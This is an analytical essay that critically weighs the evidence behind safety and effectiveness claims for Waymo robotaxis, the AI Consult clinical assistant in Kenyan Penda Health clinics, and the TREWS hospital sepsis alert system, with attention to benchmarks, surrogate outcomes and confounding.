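Teoh and colleagues did not study Atlanta, so this estimate uses Waymo's uncorrected benchmark there and their rates elsewhere. At those rates, human drivers would have had about 416 injury crashes over Waymo's mileage. Waymo had 183, which is 56 percent fewer.

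That is probably too pessimistic. The IIHS figure for San Francisco covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's driverless cars stayed roughly within the city during the study period. Many Californian crash records also lacked coordinates, so the researchers matched them by place name and may have missed some. Still, a threefold gap in the most influential city deserves an independent check, and Waymo publishes the human crashes, human miles and its own miles for each small square of the map. In *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, the magazine The Argument's reply to Zipper, Timothy Lee of the newsletter Understanding AI said that such analyses would be more credible from someone other than Waymo, but that "no one else has picked up the baton".

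Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers was "not apples to apples" because the cars had driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Excluding freeways only partly fixes this, because the human data still include fast main roads. In the IIHS data, at least 20 percent of human drivers' crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, and none of Waymo's did. The Argument replies that San Francisco's streets are more dangerous than the national average, so a local comparison helps Waymo. Both can be right, since slow, crowded streets may produce more crashes per mile but less serious ones.

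### Empty cars

A driverless car has one fewer person aboard who could be injured, and robotaxis often have no passengers either. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study, 31 were empty. At least 81 percent of the crashes involving empty Waymos injured nobody, compared with 55 percent of those involving occupied ones.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes from every US operator of driverless cars with a national sample of crashes by human drivers. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes and 66 percent of the human-driver crashes. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the 38-point gap.

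If every Waymo that crashed had carried a passenger, and the injury share had risen as in Jang's data, Waymo would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183. The reduction would be 72 percent with the correction for unreported crashes and 59 percent without it. These figures are rough, because trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

Phil Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who also examined Tesla's data, made a similar point to Zipper. A regular taxi carries one person half the time and two the other half, an average of 1.5. A robotaxi is empty half the time and carries one person the other half, an average of 0.5. He would therefore expect a third as much harm to occupants even if the robotaxi drove no better.

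Waymo replies that its injury count includes pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, and that airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside. The second reply is stronger because Waymo also had 82 percent fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and that comparison uses no correction for unreported crashes. The airbag result also depends less on San Francisco. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, where the two sources agree on human injury rates, Waymo had 77 percent fewer airbag crashes, which neither empty cars nor the 32 percent correction can explain.

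Empty miles matter differently to someone choosing between a Waymo and their own car. According to Zipper, around half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, so each mile a rider travels takes about two miles of driving. At that ratio, Waymo has 0.59 airbag crashes per million passenger-carrying miles, 63 percent fewer than the human benchmark. Empty miles put Waymo at less of a disadvantage if the alternative is an Uber, which also drives some miles without passengers.

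Zipper also argues that robotaxis could raise total deaths by making people travel more. Waymo replies that total driving would have to increase by more than 80 percent before crashes rose, but that figure doesn't follow from its crash rates. At 18 percent of the human rate of airbag crashes, Waymo would have to drive about five and a half miles for each human mile it replaced to cancel the benefit. Trips that don't replace any driving add some risk.

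### Why deaths remain hard to judge

By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed the motorcyclist.

Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided the miles by two for Zipper's article. This gives one death per 64 million miles, worse than the US average of one per 80 million. (The article originally had 123 million for the average, according to The Argument; Bloomberg has since corrected it.)

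The Argument objects that this mixes two units, much like confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. The 80 million figure is all vehicles' miles divided by all deaths, while the 64 million figure comes from counting a whole death against Waymo for each fatal crash it shared with other vehicles. The Argument calculates that human drivers, counted the same way as Waymo, are in a fatal crash every 56 million miles. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles involved. Waymo's share is then a third of a death from a three-vehicle crash and a seventh from a seven-vehicle crash. That totals 0.47 deaths, compared with an expected 1.6 for average drivers over the same distance.

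The Argument is right about the units, but two crashes are too few to settle the question either way. Even a record with no deaths would only put an upper limit on the death rate. If deaths occur independently at a true rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3, so after n miles without a death, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the rate is about 3/n.

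Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had a rate of 2.2, so Waymo's record was compatible with a rate nearly three times as high. At the human rate, the chance of no fatal crashes in 50 million miles is about one in three.

At the US average rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, drivers would cause about 3.4 deaths over 271 million miles. Even if Waymo had been in no fatal crashes, the upper limit on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, only slightly below the average.

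Waymo does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category, but it reports three crashes as "serious injury or worse". At most three were therefore fatal, unless others are missing because Waymo could not obtain the police report. At the human rate in the IIHS data, about six fatal crashes would be expected. Even at that rate, three or fewer would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time, so this is only weak evidence in Waymo's favour.

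Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, agrees that the mileage is still too low to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison needs around 2 billion miles.

The Argument proposes judging safety by outcomes more common than deaths, such as airbag deployments and serious injuries. These surrogate outcomes work well if crashes of a given severity are about equally deadly in robotaxis and human-driven cars. Liu suggests they might not be, because robotaxi passengers may wear seat belts less often. In the IIHS data, 5 of the 33 occupied Waymos had someone unbelted. But crashes of the same severity would have to be far deadlier in Waymos to cancel a 95 percent reduction in serious injuries, so Waymos probably have fewer deaths too, though this is still a prediction.

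### Remote staff, software updates and other companies

Waymo's cars can ask remote workers for help in confusing situations. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a safety claim should include information about this help. Waymo points to an audit by TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, which found that Waymo's remote-help programme followed industry best practice. The crash rates are still valid for the service as a whole, but they would become a poor guide if Waymo expanded with fewer helpers per car. Waymo does not publish how many helpers it has.

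Koopman also argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates, since a new version could be much worse than the last. Resetting it each time would leave too few miles to judge any version, but comparing older and newer miles can help check whether the pooled total hides a decline in safety. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* gives 34 airbag crashes in the first 96 million miles, against 159 expected, or 79 percent fewer. Subtracting these from the current totals leaves about 46 in the next 175 million miles, against 278 expected, or 83 percent fewer. The subtraction is approximate because Waymo sometimes revises its methods, but the result shows no sign of a decline.

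Liu told Zipper that he had not seen any "unbiased, transparent analysis" of the technology's safety. The IIHS study appeared six months later and partly meets that objection. It still relies on Waymo for the mileage, and two of its three authors had earlier co-written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers.

None of these results apply to other robotaxis. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo and Cruise with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, while Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed, crashed far more often than they did. Other robotaxi companies do not publish their driverless mileage as Waymo does, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

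## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: fewer rated errors, no proven gain for patients

In July 2025, OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health reported that clinicians with an AI assistant called AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. Penda chose at random which clinicians got the assistant, so the claim has a much better benchmark than Tesla's or Waymo's. But physicians identified the errors by reading the clinicians' notes, and the assistant works by getting clinicians to change those notes. A randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 found no clear difference in patient outcomes.

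### Red, yellow and green alerts

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship. The officer types up the visit in an electronic record. Each time the officer moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggestion. Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change their decision.

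*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes a 17-month-old with diarrhoea whose clinician had prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole. A red alert warned that the tests showed no infection that would justify it, and the clinician removed the prescription.

Penda gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from January 30 to April 18, 2025. The study covers 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. (The paper's two groups add up to only 39,579, probably because of two swapped digits. The paper lists 20,589 visits in the AI group, while OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) has 20,859.) OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it.

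A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI. They scored the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results come from the seven weeks after an induction month.

OpenAI also said that the tool would avert diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year. Clinicians without the AI made a diagnostic error in about 34.5 percent of visits, and those with it in about 29 percent. This absolute difference of 5.5 percentage points is one fewer error in every 18 visits, or 22,000 across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. The treatment error rate was about 57 percent without the AI and about 50 percent with it, which gives 29,000 visits.

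The 400,000 visits appear to include many that the study left out. Penda recorded 87,931 visits during the study, a pace of about 406,000 a year, but 40 percent of them were ineligible. Most of the ineligible visits were types for which clinicians write few notes, such as requests for a lab test or over-the-counter medicine. Applying the 5.5 percentage points only to the eligible 60 percent gives about 13,000 visits a year.

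The total also depends on what the raters counted as an error. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that unusually high baseline error rates and a non-standard measure of diagnostic error may have inflated the reductions. If a narrower definition of error had put the baseline at 10 percent, the same 16 percent relative reduction would be 1.6 percentage points, or 6,400 of 400,000 visits.

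### Alerts that clinicians did not act on

Korom and colleagues counted every visit to a clinician with access as an AI visit. Clinicians had to request advice from an earlier version of AI Consult, and did so in only about 60 percent of visits. The new version processes the notes automatically, but a clinician with access may still not read its response.

Penda could measure part of that gap because it also ran the model in "shadow mode" for the comparison group. The software sent the notes to GPT-4o and logged the colours without showing them to the clinicians. Penda then calculated a "left in red" rate for both groups, the share of visits in which the last reply in at least one category was red. If a clinician fixes the problem behind a red alert, the model checks the notes again and will probably return yellow or green.

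Without shadow mode, which ran the model but hid its alerts from clinicians in the comparison group, Penda could easily have overestimated how often clinicians responded to alerts. In that group, 45 to 50 percent of visits had a red reply the first time the model checked some part of the notes, but only about 40 percent ended with one. The clinicians resolved some alerts without seeing them, presumably because they were still writing the notes.

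At the start of the study, 35 to 40 percent of visits in both groups ended in red. OpenAI says clinicians often ignored red alerts because they did not know how important the alerts were. The software was also slow at first, and alerts did not always appear. During the induction month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit to a clinician in the AI group. The model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but Penda was not yet tracking acknowledgements, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The log shows that the AI generated advice during that visit, but this is only weak evidence that the clinician used it.

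From March, Penda worked to change how clinicians responded to the tool. Managers and respected colleagues explained it and coached clinicians individually. Penda told each clinician with access their left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers', and praised those who did well. The rate fell to 20 percent in the AI group and stayed at about 40 percent in the comparison group.

### The AI or the coaching

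The reductions in most types of error grew after the coaching began.

| Type of error | Reduction in the induction month (95% interval) | Reduction in the main period (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Investigations | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

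Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that "active deployment" matters, and they openly credit the result to the tool and the coaching together. The comparison group got neither, so the study cannot separate their effects. A clinician who hears every week that colleagues prescribe more appropriately might improve without any pop-ups.

The effect may not even have grown. If we treat the two periods as independent, chance alone would produce a change at least as large as the observed one about 7 percent of the time for treatment and about 18 percent for diagnosis. Penda also made the software faster and refined its instructions during the induction month, so an improvement in March may not have come from the coaching.

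To separate the effect of the AI from that of coaching, Penda could have randomly assigned clinicians to get the AI, coaching, both or neither. Coaching for clinicians without the AI could have used the shadow-mode alerts, perhaps in a weekly review of past visits. The combined effect is what matters to a clinic chain that plans to copy the whole programme, but a chain that only buys the software has less reason to expect 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

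### What a physician can tell from a note

A physician's rating of a note is a surrogate outcome, like hard braking in the studies of cars. It is used in place of the patient's health, which is harder to measure. In the 2025 study, raters found thousands of errors in a few weeks, while very few patients died.

A surrogate can mislead even if it correlates with the real outcome. Patients with poor notes may get worse care on average, for instance because a rushed clinician does both badly, but getting the same clinician to write more would not necessarily improve the care. The surrogate is a good guide only if changes the AI makes to the notes bring corresponding changes in patients' health.

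Suppose clinicians treat 30 of every 100 patients wrongly. They treat another 10 correctly, but their notes omit the fact that justifies the treatment, such as constant vomiting in a patient who gets an injection instead of tablets. A physician who sees only the notes marks all 40 visits as errors. If the AI gets clinicians to record the missing fact in 5 of the 10 correct visits, rated errors fall from 40 to 35, even though no patient is treated differently. That 12.5 percent drop is about the size of the reduction in treatment errors that the study found.

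In this example the AI raises the specificity of the ratings. Without it, raters correctly pass 60 of the 70 sound visits, and with it they pass 65. Random assignment cannot remove this bias, because the AI itself causes the difference in measurement. (Fuller notes can also expose mistakes that a short note would hide, so the bias could run the other way.)

Some evidence suggests that something like this happened. By the end of the study, notes in the AI group were longer, at about 600 characters against 490. History-taking errors, which depend most directly on what clinicians write down, fell the most. In one visit, a yellow alert flagged that the notes on a 10-month-old lacked the frequency and amount of loose stools, and the clinician added them. Korom and colleagues describe this as seeking missing history, but the clinician could have already asked the mother and not written down the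 answer.

Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect medicine. An alert at that point can still improve the note but may come too late to improve the care. Penda coached clinicians to write them during the visit.

Other results are harder to explain by documentation alone. Raters found inappropriate medications in 52 percent of AI visits and 59 percent of visits without AI, and probably incorrect main diagnoses in 23 percent and 26.5 percent. The metronidazole case shows how the tool can change what a patient receives. The groups were also about equal on wrong doses and missing secondary diagnoses, so longer notes did not improve ratings on every measure. But raters still relied on the symptoms in the notes to judge whether a drug was appropriate, so the drop in inappropriate medications is not completely independent of documentation.

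The effects were mostly larger in AI models' ratings than in physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, the same instructions as the physicians. The models' ratings showed 22 and 19 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group, compared with 13 percent in the physicians' ratings, and 46 percent fewer history-taking errors, compared with 32 percent. One possible explanation is that clinicians had revised their notes until an OpenAI model stopped flagging problems, and another OpenAI model then graded them. Korom and colleagues raise this possibility as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

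A more favourable explanation is that the physicians' ratings may be noisy. Pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on which visits contained errors, and random disagreement tends to hide a real difference. In most categories, the models agreed with physicians more often than physicians agreed with each other, but a grader can agree well with physicians overall and still rate notes shaped by the AI too leniently. Part of the gap also arose because a few clinicians had a large influence on the simple comparison. After a statistical adjustment for clinicians and clinics, GPT-4.1's estimate for treatment fell to 13 percent, close to the physicians' adjusted 12 percent, although its estimate for history-taking was still 39 percent, compared with their 25 percent.

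### A comparison with physicians who saw the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested ratings of notes more directly, in an experiment at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Twenty-one community health workers drafted a plan for each patient, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions without knowing which one the AI had influenced.

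The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients, and after 95 percent of visits they said the AI had helped them provide better care. The physicians found errors in 64 percent of the original plans and 63 percent of the revised ones. Judged against laboratory tests, the revised plans also would not have detected significantly more cases of malaria, urinary infection or anaemia.

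Academic physicians who had not met the patients rated the plans for 59 of them from the written record. They found errors in 63 percent of the original plans and 48 percent of the revised ones, a large improvement. The physicians who had examined these patients found errors in 93 percent of the original plans and 90 percent of the revised ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

Abaluck and colleagues criticise the Penda study for relying on retrospective review, which cannot account for what a clinician missed or chose not to record. Their own comparison also has limits, because they chose the 59 patients for their unusual ratings and the gap between the two groups of physicians is only borderline significant. Much of that gap seems to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians, who had more training, may have judged the long-term risk better,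 or the treating physicians may have known that a patient would not keep up an aggressive treatment. The Nigerian health workers also had less training than Penda's clinicians, and they got feedback only after finishing a plan. The experiment shows how far two reasonable ways of rating the same plans can diverge, but it does not show that Penda's improvement was an artefact.

Penda also called patients eight days after the visit and reached fewer than 40 percent of them. Of those reached, 3.8 percent in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their answers may partly reflect whether they got the medicine they wanted, because patients given medication that raters considered inappropriate were less likely than others to seek care elsewhere afterwards (8 percent against 12 percent).

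### Treatment failure in the randomized trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed patients rather than relying on their notes. They randomly assigned the 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The trial included 9,691 patients between April 22 and July 16, 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis.

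The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned care at a higher level, deaths and other safety events. Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians from a panel of six reviewed each reported event. None of them knew whether the clinician had the AI. The panel still had to use judgement for some safety events, such as a missed diagnosis.

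Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure with the AI were 0.77 times the odds without it (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio, which is nearly the same as a rate ratio when events are rare. Before adjustment, the AI group had eight more failures.

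As in the earlier study, notes got better ratings with the AI. Across the 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, the odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as great with the AI as without it for the diagnosis, and 1.71 times as great for the treatment plan. The trial introduced no extra incentives to use the tool, so these ratings suggest the AI can improve notes without a new coaching campaign.

Antibiotic prescribing showed no clear change. Among patients with a fever of at least 38 °C, 76 percent in the AI group got antibiotics, compared with 79 percent in the control group. The panel judged antibiotic use correct for 42 percent of these patients with the AI and 46 percent without it. Only 315 patients had such a fever, so the interval for the odds ratio of correct use is wide, from 0.48 to 1.55. Antibiotic costs were 15 US cents lower per patient with the AI, which cost 4 cents to run. The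 researchers did not plan the cost analysis in advance, and cheaper antibiotics are not necessarily more appropriate.

### How the adjustment reversed the result

The researchers assigned clinicians at random, but patients in the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. Zimmerman, the largest, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group. Pipeline had 90 and 585, and Kawangware had 329 and 24. If failure is more common at some clinics, perhaps because they see sicker patients, the group with more of its patients there will look worse.

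In this invented example, the AI reduces failures by a quarter at both clinics.

| Clinic | With AI: failures / patients | Rate | Without AI: failures / patients | Rate | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sicker patients | 90 / 3,000 | 3.0% | 40 / 1,000 | 4.0% | 0.75 |
| Healthier patients | 9 / 1,000 | 0.9% | 36 / 3,000 | 1.2% | 0.75 |
| Both | 99 / 4,000 | 2.5% | 76 / 4,000 | 1.9% | 1.30 |

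The AI looks harmful in the combined data only because three quarters of the AI's patients were at the clinic where more treatments fail. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and comparing patients within each clinic removes it.

Agweyu and colleagues did something similar with a regression model in which each clinic and each clinician can have a different underlying failure rate. The adjustment was a standard part of the trial's analysis and the imbalance is obvious, so 0.77 is a better estimate than the raw comparison. But the model had little data for each clinician, since the 196 failures amount to fewer than two per clinician. Other clinics, or differences between clinicians, probably contributed to the reversal along with Zimmerman. For Zimmerman alone to turn a ratio of 0.77 into the raw 1.08, its failure rate would have to be about 4.6 times that of the other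 clinics, which is unlikely.

The trial's estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent confirmations. The model that produced the estimates pulls each clinic's result towards the overall result, especially when the clinic has few failures.

Missing patients add a little uncertainty. The researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. That is about 1 percent of all patients, but each group had only about 100 failures, so the missing outcomes could affect the comparison.

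### Why 9,691 patients were too few

The trial's result is consistent with the 2025 study. If the AI reduces treatment errors by 12.7 percent and every treatment failure results from such an error, failures would also fall by 12.7 percent, from 2.0 to about 1.75 percent of patients. The ratio would be 0.87, well inside the trial's interval. If only half of failures came from treatment errors, the ratio would be about 0.94.

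The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall from 2 percent to 1 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.75 percent, a trial would need about 89,000 patients if their outcomes were independent. But patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information. The researchers allowed for this by multiplying their sample size by 1.5, and doing the same here raises the total to about 134,000.

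Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, gave NPR a similar estimate, saying that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Agweyu and colleagues also put the number at more than 100,000, but for rarer events such as hospitalization and death.

Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, says that even meaningful improvements in clinical reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly. This is a good reason not to treat the trial as proof that AI Consult does nothing. It also limits the value of rated errors as a surrogate for patient outcomes, because if most patients recover anyway, 22,000 fewer visits with diagnostic errors could mean far fewer than 22,000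 patients spared harm.

The evidence on safety is thin for the same reason. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the AI's advice actively caused harm, but they relied on 12 incident reports from nearly 40,000 visits. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports a separate review of visits in which clinicians used the tool. Reviewers looking specifically for bad advice found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, about 8 percent, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was completely gone from the final version.

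### The effect among clinicians who used it

The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and considered 92 percent of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The effect of access to AI Consult could therefore understate the effect of following its advice, just as limited use reduces the measured effect of fitting cars with automation.

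Simply comparing visits in which clinicians followed the advice with visits in which they did not would undo the benefit of random assignment, a problem that also affects studies of hospital sepsis alerts. The usual alternative is the kind of estimate that Ni and colleagues made for Alibaba, which keeps the groups as the researchers assigned them and divides:

effect among users = effect of access ÷ (share using the AI with access − share using it without access).

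If access changes nothing for clinicians who ignore the AI, its whole effect must come from those who use it. If access has an effect of 6 points and 60 percent of clinicians with access use the AI, the effect among users is 10 points (6 ÷ 0.6). If 10 percent of the control group also used the AI, the effect is 12 points (6 ÷ 0.5). In that case, the result strictly applies to clinicians who use the AI because they have access, since those who would use it anyway do so in both groups.

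The calculation assumes that access affects errors only through use (as the analyst defines "use"), that one clinician's access does not affect another's patients, and that nobody uses the AI less because they have access. The first two assumptions are doubtful for AI Consult.

In the 2025 study, the estimated effect among users depends on how "use" is defined. Access reduced treatment errors by 7.2 points. If "use" means that the model checked the notes and could show its reply, use was close to 100 percent with access and zero without, so the effect among users is also about 7.2 points. If "use" means fixing a problem behind a red alert, the left-in-red rates suggest that use was about 20 points higher with access, and the estimated effect becomes 7.2 ÷ 0.2 = 36 points.

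That second result is suspiciously large. Physicians found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits where the final treatment alert was red and 34 percent of those where it was green. Even if turning a red alert green accounted for that whole difference, it would prevent an error in only about 34 percent of those visits, and many fixes probably only moved the alert to yellow, where the error rate was 54 percent. Access to AI Consult must have influenced ratings in other ways too, such as through yellow alerts or fuller notes.

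Coaching is one of those other ways. Clinicians got it because they were in the AI group, and it could have improved their decisions even in visits without an alert. The formula would attribute that improvement to the visits in which they resolved an alert.

Learning causes the same problem. The share of AI-group visits that started in red fell from 45 to 35 percent during the study, while the comparison group stayed at 45 to 50. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes before the AI flags them. A clinician who has learned not to prescribe unnecessary antibiotics triggers no alert, so logged use of the AI falls while its effect on care may be growing. The smaller difference in use then increases the calculated effect per use.

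Clinicians' learning also makes it harder to interpret results for visits with at least one red alert. In those visits, clinicians with the AI made 31.5 percent fewer diagnostic errors than clinicians without it, compared with 16 percent fewer in all visits. But clinicians with the AI had stopped making some of the mistakes that trigger alerts, so their remaining visits with red alerts may have involved harder cases or less engaged clinicians. Visits with red alerts are therefore not comparable between the two groups in the way that all visits are.

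Agweyu and colleagues treated every patient in the AI group as fully exposed and did not estimate an effect among users. Their per-protocol analysis, which excludes departures from the trial's plan, also gave an odds ratio of 0.77, but a departure meant that a patient saw a clinician from the wrong group, not that the clinician ignored the advice. Dividing by a measure of use would not have made the result more conclusive. If use differed by 50 percentage points between the groups, the estimate would double from 5 to 10 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the interval would widen from 13 fewer to 1 more, to 26 fewer to 2 more.

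Clinicians with and without the AI also worked in the same clinics, where they could learn from each other. One clinician in the 2025 study noticed better notes and "a ripple effect on non users of AI". The trial began in the same chain four days after that study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may already have had the tool for eleven weeks. Anything they learned from it would shrink the difference between the groups, even though they would be correctly recorded as having no access during the trial.

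## Hospital sepsis alerts: comparing fast and slow responses

News reports on TREWS, an AI system that warns hospital staff about sepsis, often credit it with an 18 percent reduction in deaths. The figure comes from a 2022 study at five US hospitals, which compared patients whose clinicians responded quickly to a TREWS alert with patients whose clinicians did not. Unlike Penda's trial, which compared clinicians with and without an AI, the TREWS study had no group without the AI.

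Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction that occurs when the body responds abnormally to an infection, according to *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis*. Biesack (2026), in *Beyond the Alert*, calls it the third leading cause of death in US hospitals. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, but its early signs can look like those of milder illnesses.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which reads each patient's electronic record and raises an alert when the risk of sepsis looks high. A clinician can then confirm on the TREWS page that the patient seems to have sepsis, or dismiss the alert. One of the developers, Suchi Saria, founded Bayesian Health, which sells the system. The company spent years working with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get it cleared, according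 to MedCity News (2026).

### What the 18 percent compares

Roy Adams and colleagues published the study in *Nature Medicine*. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients, and the main analysis covers the 6,877 who had sepsis and an alert before their first antibiotics. Clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of them. For the other 2,657, clinicians confirmed it later, dismissed it or never responded.

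After adjustment for how sick the patients were and other differences, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives the relative reduction as 18.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 9.4 to 27.0. These two figures imply death rates of about 14.3 percent with prompt confirmation and 17.6 percent without it.

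CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* carefully reports that patients were 18 percent less likely to die "when clinicians acted on" the alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a "prospective multisite trial" that showed reduced sepsis mortality. The study was prospective, but nobody assigned patients to a fast or slow response, and no group went without TREWS.

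The alert might save lives by drawing clinicians' attention to something they had missed. A prompt response might save lives whether or not the software caused it. Or the patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed quickly might have had sepsis that was easier to recognise and been more likely to survive anyway.

The last explanation, confounding by indication, could produce the whole difference. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis and 12 percent of them die, while another 1,000 have vague symptoms and 20 percent die. Neither the alert nor the response has any effect. Clinicians promptly confirm the alert for 800 of the obvious cases and 400 of the vague ones.

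| Patients | Confirmed within 3 hours: deaths / patients | Not confirmed: deaths / patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious sepsis | 96 / 800 | 24 / 200 |
| Vague symptoms | 80 / 400 | 120 / 600 |
| All | 176 / 1,200 (14.7%) | 144 / 800 (18.0%) |

In this example, the death rate is 19 percent lower with prompt confirmation, even though the alert had no effect. The real study adjusted for vital signs, laboratory results and other illnesses, so this could explain its result only if "obvious" patients differed in ways the adjustment missed.

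### Alerts at random times

Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, tried to reproduce the result with an alert that could not help patients. Using past records from two health systems, they simulated coin flips for each patient, starting at arrival in the emergency department, and counted the first heads as an alert.

Next, they simulated the clinicians' responses. Blood lactate often rises in sepsis, and doctors tend to test for it when they already suspect the condition. Of the patients who had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L when the imaginary alert fired, they put 60 percent in the "prompt response" group. They put everyone else, including patients with no lactate result, in the comparison group.

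In the first health system, 3.3 percent of the prompt group died, compared with 6.4 percent of the comparison group. In the second, the rates were 3.6 and 5.1 percent. The differences remained after Nemati and colleagues adjusted for age, lactate level and severity of illness, but disappeared when they adjusted for whether the patient had a lactate result at all.

In *Addressing the 'coin flip model' and the role of 'process of care'*, Adams, Henry and Saria (2022) replied that clinicians would not respond to a random alert in this way. The simulated groups also differed from each other much more than the real ones did. In the first health system, 82 percent of the simulated prompt group had lactate above 2 mmol/L, compared with 12 percent of the comparison group. In the TREWS study, the figures were 75 and 61 percent.

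Still, the reply shows that the suspicion was partly right. Before the alert, clinicians had ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, for 70.1 percent of the promptly confirmed patients and 51.4 percent of the others. They had also ordered lactate tests and fluids more often for the first group.

Adams and colleagues repeated their analysis, also adjusting for these orders, the time of day, and how busy the unit was. The relative reduction in deaths fell from 18.7 percent to 15.2 percent (interval 6.3 to 23.7). The association remained, so the coin-flip simulation does not explain the whole result.

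But a list of orders doesn't include everything a doctor noticed at the bedside. If obvious sepsis in the example above were as unevenly divided between the groups as blood cultures were in the study, it would lower the death rate by about 9 percent even if the alert did nothing. Another difference of that size, missing from the records, would account for more than half of the remaining 15 percent. Hidden differences could also make the alert look less helpful than it is, because more of the promptly confirmed patients had high lactate, a sign of severe illness.

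Both sides had a commercial interest. Saria's company sells TREWS, and Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded Healcisio, a startup from the University of California San Diego (UCSD).

### How much the alert could have added

In the two groups combined, clinicians had ordered a blood culture before the alert for 4,324 of the 6,877 patients, or 63 percent. So they probably suspected an infection in most patients before the TREWS alert, though the alert may still have prompted someone to act on the suspicion.

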